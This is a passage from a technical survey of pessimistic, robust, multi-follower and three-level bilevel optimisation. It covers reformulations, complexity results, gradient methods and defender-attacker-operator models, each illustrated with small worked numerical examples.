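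Solvers accept responses within some tolerance ε of the follower's optimum, and the computed value converges to the pessimistic value only if ε shrinks faster than θ. In the game with T and B, the follower's adjusted costs for θ = 0.1 are −0.2 and −0.3 after T, and −0.1 and −0.4 after B. With a tolerance below 0.1, the leader correctly chooses T and expects a cost above 2. With a tolerance of 0.3, every response is acceptable and the leader chooses B, the optimistic answer. Stein and Zemkoho print the reverse condition, that θ shrinks faster than ε. Convergence to the pessimistic value also requires continuous F and f and a closed, bounded set of follower options that does not depend on x.

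A different reduction replaces the follower with two followers. One chooses z to minimise f, and the other chooses y to maximise F subject to f(x, y) ≤ f(x, z). In equilibrium z is a best response, so y is the best response that is worst for the leader. If both followers' problems are convex, KKT conditions can replace them, but the result has two sets of complementarity constraints.

### A single level without complementarity

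The 2026 reformulation by Stein and Zemkoho avoids complementarity constraints by computing upper limits on the leader's cost. In Schmidt's game, let y be a best response and z any response. Then y, 1 − y and xy − xz are all non-negative, the last because z cannot be better for the follower than y. Adding them to the leader's cost with non-negative weights u₁, u₂ and w gives

x² + y + u₁y + u₂(1 − y) + w(xy − xz),

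which is at least the leader's cost for every best response. If the weights satisfy 1 + u₁ − u₂ + wx = 0, then y cancels out and the total is x² + u₂ − wxz. This limits the leader's cost however the follower breaks ties, and by duality the lowest such limit is exactly the worst cost. At x = −0.1, for example, w = 10 and u₁ = u₂ = z = 0 give 0.01, the true value.

Duality has turned the inner maximum into a minimum, so the leader can minimise x² + u₂ − wxz over x, z and the weights together. This does not work in the optimistic version, where duality would turn the inner minimum into a maximum.

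The reformulation needs several assumptions for every x:

- F is concave in y, so that finding the worst response is a convex problem.
- The follower's objective and inequality constraints are convex in y, and its equality constraints are linear in y.
- A worst response exists, and the best-response set satisfies a weak constraint qualification there.

The leader's variables can be restricted to integers, but the follower's cannot. Linear games meet the conditions and become quadratic programs with linear constraints and a non-convex objective. The example with two valleys violates both convexity assumptions, because the follower's problem is non-convex and (y + 1)² is convex in y rather than concave.

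If the game has no solution, neither does the reformulation. In Schmidt's game, w = 1/|x| grows without limit as x approaches 0 from below. A solver that caps w at 100 returns x = −0.01, with a cost of 0.0001, which is a good decision. The returned y and z may not be responses the follower would choose, so the leader has to solve the follower's problem again at the final x.

Standard constraint qualifications can hold for this reformulation, unlike for the KKT and optimal-value ones. But Stein and Zemkoho prove that the usual second-order test for a strict local optimum fails at every KKT point, so they recommend methods that use only first derivatives. They tested the reformulation on six small textbook games with a global search heuristic. The heuristic solved all six with this reformulation, but four and three with two older reformulations that use complementarity constraints. These tests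 are weak evidence of how the reformulation would perform on larger games.

For large games, *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces φ with a smooth approximation that penalises responses that are worse for the follower than z. Each round takes one gradient step in each of x, y and z, and noisy gradients are enough. The method also requires F to be concave in y, f to be convex in y, and the follower's options not to depend on x. Under further conditions, it is guaranteed to approach a C-stationary point, but this is the weakest of the three grades described earlier.

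### Followers who are only nearly rational

A real follower may even choose an action that is not optimal for it. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) lists several causes: the leader may misjudge the follower's payoffs, the follower may misread the leader's strategy, or the follower may fail to find its best response. The paper's solution concept covers all of them by assuming that the follower picks the action that is worst for the leader among those within δ of the follower's best payoff.

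In the two-by-two game solved earlier with linear programs, the optimal commitment earns the leader 2.5 but leaves the follower indifferent. Suppose the follower may accept a payoff up to 0.1 below its best. The leader can then play U with probability just under 0.45. This makes L more than 0.1 worse for the follower, so the follower won't choose it, and the leader earns almost 2.45, a loss of just over 0.05.

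This fragility is typical of mixed commitments. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) explains that the optimal mix sits at a corner of the region where the follower prefers the action the leader wants, so a small error can push the follower into another action. Moving the mix inside the region reduces the leader's payoff only slightly. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that in almost all finite games the optimal commitment is stable if it is a single action and unstable otherwise, because a single leader action almost never leaves the follower with a tie.

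With coupling constraints, a near-optimal response from the follower can make the leader's decision infeasible as well as worsen its objective value. In an example from *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019), the leader minimises x ≥ 0 subject to y ≥ 1 − x/10, and the follower maximises y subject to y ≤ 1 + x/10. The optimum is x = 0 and y = 1, but if the follower chooses y = 0.9, the leader's constraint is violated. To tolerate a shortfall of 0.1, the leader needs 1 + x/10 − 0.1 ≥ 1 − x/10, so x must be at least 0.5.

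For linear games, the method uses a linear program to find the worst tolerated response for each coupling constraint. The multipliers of that program lie in a region that does not depend on x or y, so the method lists the region's corners only once. It then requires that, for each constraint, at least one corner proves that no tolerated response violates it. This condition can be encoded in a mixed-integer program.

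### What protection costs

Besançon and colleagues first checked ordinary optimistic solutions on 100 linear games, which they built from a public library by moving 6 of the follower's 20 constraints to the leader. In 57 games, the solution failed when the follower could miss its optimum by 1% (or by 0.05, if larger). In another 12, it failed only at larger tolerances, up to three times the follower's optimal value. Moving the constraints created coupling constraints that the original games did not have, so the failure rate in real applications could be quite different.

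They then solved protected versions of random games. Of 1,000 games with five variables and five constraints per player, 366 had no protected solution at a tolerance of 0.01 and 676 had none at a tolerance of 12. Of 200 games with ten of each, 78 had none at the lower tolerance and 123 had none at the higher. When a protected solution existed, the leader's objective was usually only slightly worse than in the optimistic solution. This comparison excludes the games with no protected solution, where the follower's mistakes matter most.

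The method also takes much more computing time than solving the optimistic versions of the games. On a laptop, the main optimisation took 0.2 seconds on average for the five-variable games and 207 seconds for the ten-variable ones, although half of the ten-variable games finished within 15 seconds. For the 70 library games that the method solved to optimality, the median was almost six minutes, and listing the corners took another 21 seconds on average. To save time, the method solves the optimistic version first and stops if it has no solution.

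## What happens with several followers or more than two levels?

With several followers, the leader has to predict an equilibrium among them, and there may be many equilibria or none. With three or more levels, the follower has a follower of its own, and each added linear level raises the worst-case difficulty by one complexity class. Usable methods exist for small finite games, for followers with a single smooth equilibrium, and for some attack-defence models, but not for general non-linear problems with three levels.

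### Followers who respond to each other

Suppose the leader in Stackelberg's duopoly faces two followers, who choose outputs y₁ and y₂ at the same time. The price is 12 − x − y₁ − y₂. The first follower's best response is (12 − x − y₂)/2 and the second's is (12 − x − y₁)/2, so each depends on the other. The condition y ∈ S(x) therefore means that y₁ and y₂ form an equilibrium, with each a best response to the other at the given x. The only such pair is y₁ = y₂ = (12 − x)/3. The leader's profit is x(12 − x)/3, which is highest at x = 6, where it is 12.

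Merging the followers into one who maximises their joint profit would give the wrong answer. At x = 6 the merged follower would produce 3 instead of 4, and the leader would expect a profit of 18.

The followers can have many equilibria even if each of them always has a single best response. In an example based on *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?* (Aussel, Salas and Schmidt, 2026), the leader chooses x, one follower minimises c subject to c ≥ d − x, and the other minimises d subject to d ≥ c. All three variables lie between 0 and 1. For positive x the only equilibrium is c = d = 0, but at x = 0 every pair with c = d is an equilibrium. Suppose the leader minimises x + c. In the optimistic version, the best decision is x = 0, with cost 0. In the pessimistic version, the cost is 1 at x = 0 and equals x for positive x, so the leader can get arbitrarily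 close to 0 but has no best decision.

The followers may also have no equilibrium. Suppose one follower minimises a subject to a ≥ b − x and a ≥ b − (1 − x), and the other minimises b subject to b ≥ a. The first sets a below b by the smaller of x and 1 − x, while the second sets b equal to a. Both can hold only if x is 0 or 1. The leader has to choose an x for which the followers have an equilibrium, so these two linear followers make its choice binary.

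### One follower or an extra level

Aussel and colleagues prove that an optimistic game with any number of followers is equivalent to one with a single follower. The leader announces a prediction ŷ of all the followers' decisions. The single follower then chooses, for each original follower, the best response to the others' predicted decisions, and a coupling constraint requires the result to equal ŷ. In the game with two followers at x = 6, the prediction (2, 2) satisfies this constraint because the best response to 2 is 2, while (1.5, 1.5) violates it because the best response to 1.5 is 2.25.

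This rewriting keeps linear games linear, so their optimistic version remains NP-complete as long as the followers affect each other only through their constraints. The pessimistic version is in NP with one follower but Σ₂ᵖ-complete with two, even without coupling constraints.

The proof takes the construction that made the leader pack items whole in a linear game and applies it to the followers. The first follower packs fractions y of some items into a bag and is indifferent between all packings that fit. The second follower's response is positive if any fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1, but the first follower's constraints rule out a positive response. An equilibrium therefore exists only if every y is 0 or 1, and the same construction restricts the leader's x in the same way. The equilibria are then all the whole-item packings that fit, and a pessimistic leader has to guard against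 the most valuable one. This two-level knapsack game was already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### Finite games with two or more followers

*Bilevel programming methods for computing single-leader-multi-follower equilibria* (Basilico, Coniglio and colleagues, 2019) studies finite games in which the followers play a Nash equilibrium. It shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader at least 1/p of the optimal payoff for any polynomial p in the size of the input (the problem is not in Poly-APX). This holds for both the optimistic and the pessimistic versions, even with two followers and a single leader action.

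The proof builds a followers' game from a logical formula. The game always has an equilibrium that gives the leader a payoff of order 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of actions. It has another that gives the leader about 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. An algorithm that guaranteed even a tiny fraction of the optimum would therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

The optimistic version can be solved exactly by writing down the followers' equilibrium conditions. If v₁ is the first follower's highest achievable payoff, each of its actions must either have probability zero or yield exactly v₁. Yes-or-no variables encode this choice, as in the big-M method for linear games. A valid M is easy to find here because v₁ cannot exceed the largest payoff in the table. The expected payoffs still contain products of the players' probabilities. The most effective formulation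 gives each product its own variable and requires the products over all combinations of actions to sum to 1.

Basilico and colleagues tested this on random games, allowing an hour per game. Some were polymatrix games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games against each of the others. The table gives the largest sizes they report solving to optimality.

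| Setting | One payoff table for all players | Polymatrix |
|---|---|---|
| Two followers, leader may randomise | 9 actions each | 15 actions each |
| Five followers, leader may randomise | 4 actions each | 7 actions each |
| Two followers, leader must choose a single action | 20 actions each | 50 actions each |

In the last row, the method goes through the leader's actions one at a time. For each action, a linear program finds the leader's highest payoff in any correlated equilibrium among the followers. This is an upper limit on the leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, so the method can skip actions whose limit is too low. For larger games where the leader may randomise, the solver got within 15% of the optimum with up to 25 actions and two followers. A local solver restarted 30 times was much faster, but its answers were poor even with seven actions.

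For the pessimistic version, Basilico and colleagues search over the leader's mixed strategies and compute the worst equilibrium for the leader under each one. The search has no guarantee of solution quality. On the optimistic version, where they could compare its results with the optimum, it reached about 90% of the optimum on average with up to 10 actions.

If the followers cannot randomise, the optimistic version can be solved with one linear program for each combination of follower actions, which takes polynomial time when the number of followers is fixed. But the pessimistic version is NP-hard.

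### Followers who face only the leader

The problem is easier when the followers don't affect each other. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti, 2018) gives an example in which a guard patrols an airport, a bank and a church, and two gangs each pick a target. The first gang gains 8, 4 or 6 from a successful crime at the airport, bank or church respectively, and the second gains 6, 8 or 4. A gang gets nothing if the guard is at its target, and the guard earns 9, 5 or 7 for each gang it catches there.

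With two gangs and three targets there are nine combinations of follower actions, and a separate linear program finds the guard's best mix for each. In the best combination for the guard, both gangs go to the airport. The guard spends 35% of its time there, 51% at the bank and 14% at the church, which leaves the first gang indifferent between the airport and the church, and the second between the airport and the bank. The guard's expected payoff is 18 × 0.35, or about 6.3. If the gangs might break these ties the other way, the guard can still get arbitrarily close to this payoff by making the airport slightly more attractive to them.

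Ten gangs would require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 linear programs. De Nittis and colleagues treat such a game as an equivalent Bayesian game with one follower, whose possible types are the gangs. Both the optimistic and the pessimistic versions therefore take polynomial time if the number of followers is fixed. If the number isn't fixed, the problem is Poly-APX-hard, even when the guard doesn't care which gang it catches. When the followers affect each other in a polymatrix game and may not randomise, the pessimistic version is not in Poly-APX even for a fixed number of followers, unless P = NP.

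Independent followers also allow larger problems to be split up. *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem* has a separate follower for each scenario, and some of each follower's variables must be whole numbers. Its method solves each scenario with its own copy of the leader's decision, penalises differences between the copies, and adds cuts from known follower responses. If all feasible sets are bounded, it reaches a solution within a chosen tolerance of the global optimum in finitely many steps.

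Road tolls are a common case in which followers interact, because drivers slow each other down. *Mixed-Integer Optimization Techniques for Robust Bilevel Problems with Here-and-Now Followers* (Beck, 2025) models drivers who protect themselves against uncertain travel costs. This leads to a non-convex problem with integer variables, which general-purpose solvers can handle.

### Gradient methods for several followers

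A gradient method needs the followers' equilibrium to be unique and to change smoothly with x. Uniqueness can fail even if each follower's objective is strongly convex in that follower's own decision. For example, if each of two followers i minimises yᵢ² + 3y₁y₂ − 3yᵢ with yᵢ between 0 and 1, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) are all equilibria. This happens because each follower's decision changes the slope of the other's objective more than the slope of its own.

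The usual assumption is therefore that the followers' game is strongly monotone. Let V(y) be the list of slopes of each follower's objective in its own decision. For some fixed μ > 0, any two sets of decisions y and y′ must satisfy

(V(y′) − V(y)) · (y′ − y) ≥ μ‖y′ − y‖².

The two-follower version of the duopoly satisfies this condition with μ = 1. To find the hypergradient, we differentiate both followers' optimality conditions with respect to the leader's output, which gives 2y₁′ + y₂′ = −1 and y₁′ + 2y₂′ = −1. So each follower cuts its output by a third of a unit for every extra unit the leader makes.

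Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, extend the penalty method to k followers so that it needs only first derivatives. In each round, their method:

1. solves the followers' game approximately at the current x, which gives decisions z;
2. minimises the leader's objective plus λ times each follower's excess cost, holding the other followers at z;
3. moves x along the resulting slope and increases λ.

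They state that the method brings the hypergradient below ε in on the order of k²ε^(−6−α) gradient evaluations, where α can be any small positive number. It takes about ε⁻² leader steps, and most of the evaluations go into solving the followers' game ever more accurately. Making ε ten times smaller requires over a million times as many evaluations, compared with 56 to 100 times as many for the best methods with one follower and exact gradients, depending on how smooth the functions are.

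But the update as written gives the wrong slope when the followers affect each other. In the game above at x = 6, it estimates the slope of the leader's profit as close to 2 for large λ, when the true slope is 0. The estimate reaches zero only near x = 12, where the leader earns nothing. The formula differentiates each follower's cost in x while holding the other follower fixed, so each follower appears to cut its output by half a unit, instead of a third, for each unit increase in x. The paper also assumes that each follower's cost is jointly strongly convex in x and its own decision, but adding x² to both costs achieves this and changes nothing else. The formula is correct for followers who don't affect each other, like the two gangs, but otherwise the leader needs the second derivatives that the method was meant to avoid.

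### Several leaders

With several leaders, each leader solves a bilevel program that takes the other leaders' decisions as given, and the leaders' decisions must form an equilibrium. Such a game is called an equilibrium problem with equilibrium constraints, or EPEC. Aussel and colleagues call a 2005 paper by Pang and Fukushima the seminal work.

An EPEC may have no solution, because the leaders' problems are usually not convex. In a well-known example, two leaders choose x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the follower responds with y, the larger of 0 and 1 − x₁ − x₂. The first leader minimises x₁/2 + y and the second minimises −x₂/2 − y. The first leader's best choice is x₁ = 1 − x₂. The second leader's best choice is x₂ = 0 if x₁ < 1/2, x₂ = 1 if x₁ > 1/2, and either if x₁ = 1/2. No pair (x₁, x₂) satisfies both conditions.

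The usual method is to solve the leaders' problems one at a time, each against the others' latest decisions, until no decision changes. In the example, x₂ = 0 leads to x₁ = 1, then to x₂ = 1, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 again, so the method cycles. When it converges, the result is an equilibrium only if the last round solved every leader's problem to global optimality.

### A linear game with three levels

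Suppose a defender chooses an amount of protection x between 0 and 3. An attacker sees this and chooses an effort y between 0 and 3. An operator then keeps the damage z as low as it can, subject to z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y − x. The attacker maximises 2z − y and the defender minimises x + 2z. One can solve the game from the bottom up:

- The operator chooses the larger of 0 and y − x.
- The attacker's payoff is −y as long as y is below x, and y − 2x above that. It is highest at one of the two ends, with 0 at y = 0 and 3 − 2x at y = 3. The attacker therefore chooses y = 3 if x is below 1.5 and y = 0 if x is above 1.5.
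- The defender's cost is 6 − x if x is below 1.5, and x if it is above.

At x = 1.5 the attacker is indifferent. In the optimistic version it does nothing and the defender's cost is 1.5. A cautious defender would choose x slightly above 1.5.

Once the operator's response is substituted, the attacker's problem has two local optima, like that of the follower with two valleys, and the defender's cost jumps from 4.5 down to 1.5. The extra level makes the middle player's problem non-convex, even though each player's own objective and constraints are linear.

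### One complexity class per level

Jeroslow proved in 1985 that a linear game with k levels is at least as hard as every problem in the class k − 1 steps up the polynomial hierarchy. Sugishita and Carvalho prove in *Decision Problems in Multilevel Linear Programming* (2026) that the optimistic version is no harder than the hardest problems in that class.

| Levels | All variables real | Some variables 0 or 1 |
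|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | NP-complete |
| 2 | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| 3 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
| 4 | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | Σ₄ᵖ-complete |

Questions in Σ₃ᵖ have the form "is there an x such that for every y there is a z ...". The results still hold if only the last player has constraints, every variable lies between 0 and 1, and all the numbers in the input are small. If the number of levels is part of the input, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is not known whether the problem is in PSPACE when the variables are real.

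Sugishita and Carvalho build their proof from the bottom up, as in the example. The last player's optimal value is a piecewise linear function of the earlier decisions, so the previous player's is too, and so on. There can be a huge number of pieces, but each has a short description. So if a linear game has an optimal solution, it has one whose numbers are fractions of limited length. In contrast, Nash gave a three-player finite game whose only equilibrium involves irrational numbers.

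Buchheim removed the last level of a two-level problem by guessing its optimal basis, but this can fail with three levels. Suppose the last player minimises z subject to z ≥ y − 1 and z ≥ 0, and the middle player maximises z over y ≥ 0. The middle player can increase z without limit by increasing y, so the game has no solution. Guessing the basis with z = 0, which is valid only for y ≤ 1, restricts the middle player to that range, and the game then appears to have a solution. The guess is harmless with two levels because it restricts only the leader, and the best guess still gives the leader's optimum, but with three levels it can remove options that the middle player would have chosen.

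Parametric programming does the bottom-up calculation systematically. It divides the possible earlier decisions into regions and computes a formula for the last player's response in each. It works when the last player's constraints are linear and its objective is linear or convex quadratic. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints (twenty inequalities allow over a million combinations of binding constraints), so the method suits only small problems.

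### Attack and defence

Much of the practical work on three-level games concerns a defender, an attacker and an operator who limits the damage. These games are easier to solve than the general case because the defender and the attacker usually have directly opposed interests, and the defender and the operator are on the same side.

For example, a town needs 6 MW of power and has three lines that carry 2, 3 and 4 MW. The defender can protect one line, and the attacker then cuts the other two. Column-and-constraint generation, a method from 2013, finds the best protection by building a list of attacks one at a time. It chooses the best protection against the attacks on the list, which gives a lower bound on the loss. It then finds the worst attack on that protection, which gives an upper bound, and adds that attack to the list.

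| Round | Protected line | Lower bound | Worst attack | Loss | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 MW | 0 | 3 and 4 MW | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 MW | 0 | 2 and 3 MW | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 MW | 1 | 2 and 4 MW | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 MW | 2 | 2 and 3 MW | 2 | 2 |

The bounds meet in the fourth round, so the defender should protect the 4 MW line and will lose 2 MW. Each new attack adds a copy of the operator's variables and constraints to the defender's problem, which gives the method its name. According to *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (2026), the number of rounds is at most proportional to the number of corners of the attacker's feasible set. The number of corners can be exponential, so this guarantee is weak for large networks. If the operator's problem is linear, finding the worst attack is a bilevel problem that duality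 can reduce to a single level.

*Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) describes a model of this kind in which the defender protects parts of a power grid and its communication system. Each solution is valid only for one defence budget, one attack budget and one pattern of demand, so a planner who wants to compare several budgets or demand patterns has to solve the model again for each case.

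### Non-linear levels

A non-linear game with three levels can be easy to solve. If three firms in Stackelberg's market choose one after another, the last produces z = (12 − x − y)/2 and the middle one produces y = (12 − x)/2, so the price is (12 − x)/4. The leader chooses x = 6 and earns 9, compared with 12 when the other two firms choose at the same time after it.

Gradient methods do this calculation with slopes. For each extra unit of x, the middle firm cuts its output by 1/2. The last firm cuts its own by 1/2 in response to the leader and raises it by 1/4 in response to the middle firm's cut. *On computing Goldstein approximate second-order stationary points of structured nonsmooth nonconvex programs* (2026) describes the general form of this nested hypergradient, which has an explicit formula that needs only matrix products. Both lower levels must have unique optima, and further technical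 assumptions are needed for the leader's objective to be smooth once both responses are included. The middle player's slope already contains second derivatives of the last player's objective, so differentiating it again requires third derivatives.

*A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* (2025) covers noisy gradients. *First-order Constrained Trilevel Optimization Over Distributed Networks for Robust Coreset Selection* (2026) allows constraints at all three levels, with the data spread over several computers, and proves a convergence rate. It also notes that even finding a feasible point for a three-level problem requires solving a bilevel problem.

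The global methods for non-convex followers don't extend directly to three levels, because their cuts need a formula for the follower's cost at a fixed alternative ŷ. The middle player's cost of choosing ŷ depends on how the last player would respond to x and ŷ, so every cut contains another optimisation problem. If the last player's problem is linear or strictly convex quadratic and small, parametric programming can give that response as a formula. If it is non-convex, evaluating even one cut at one x requires solving it to global optimality. Sugishita and Carvalho leave the complexity of non-linear levels to future work.
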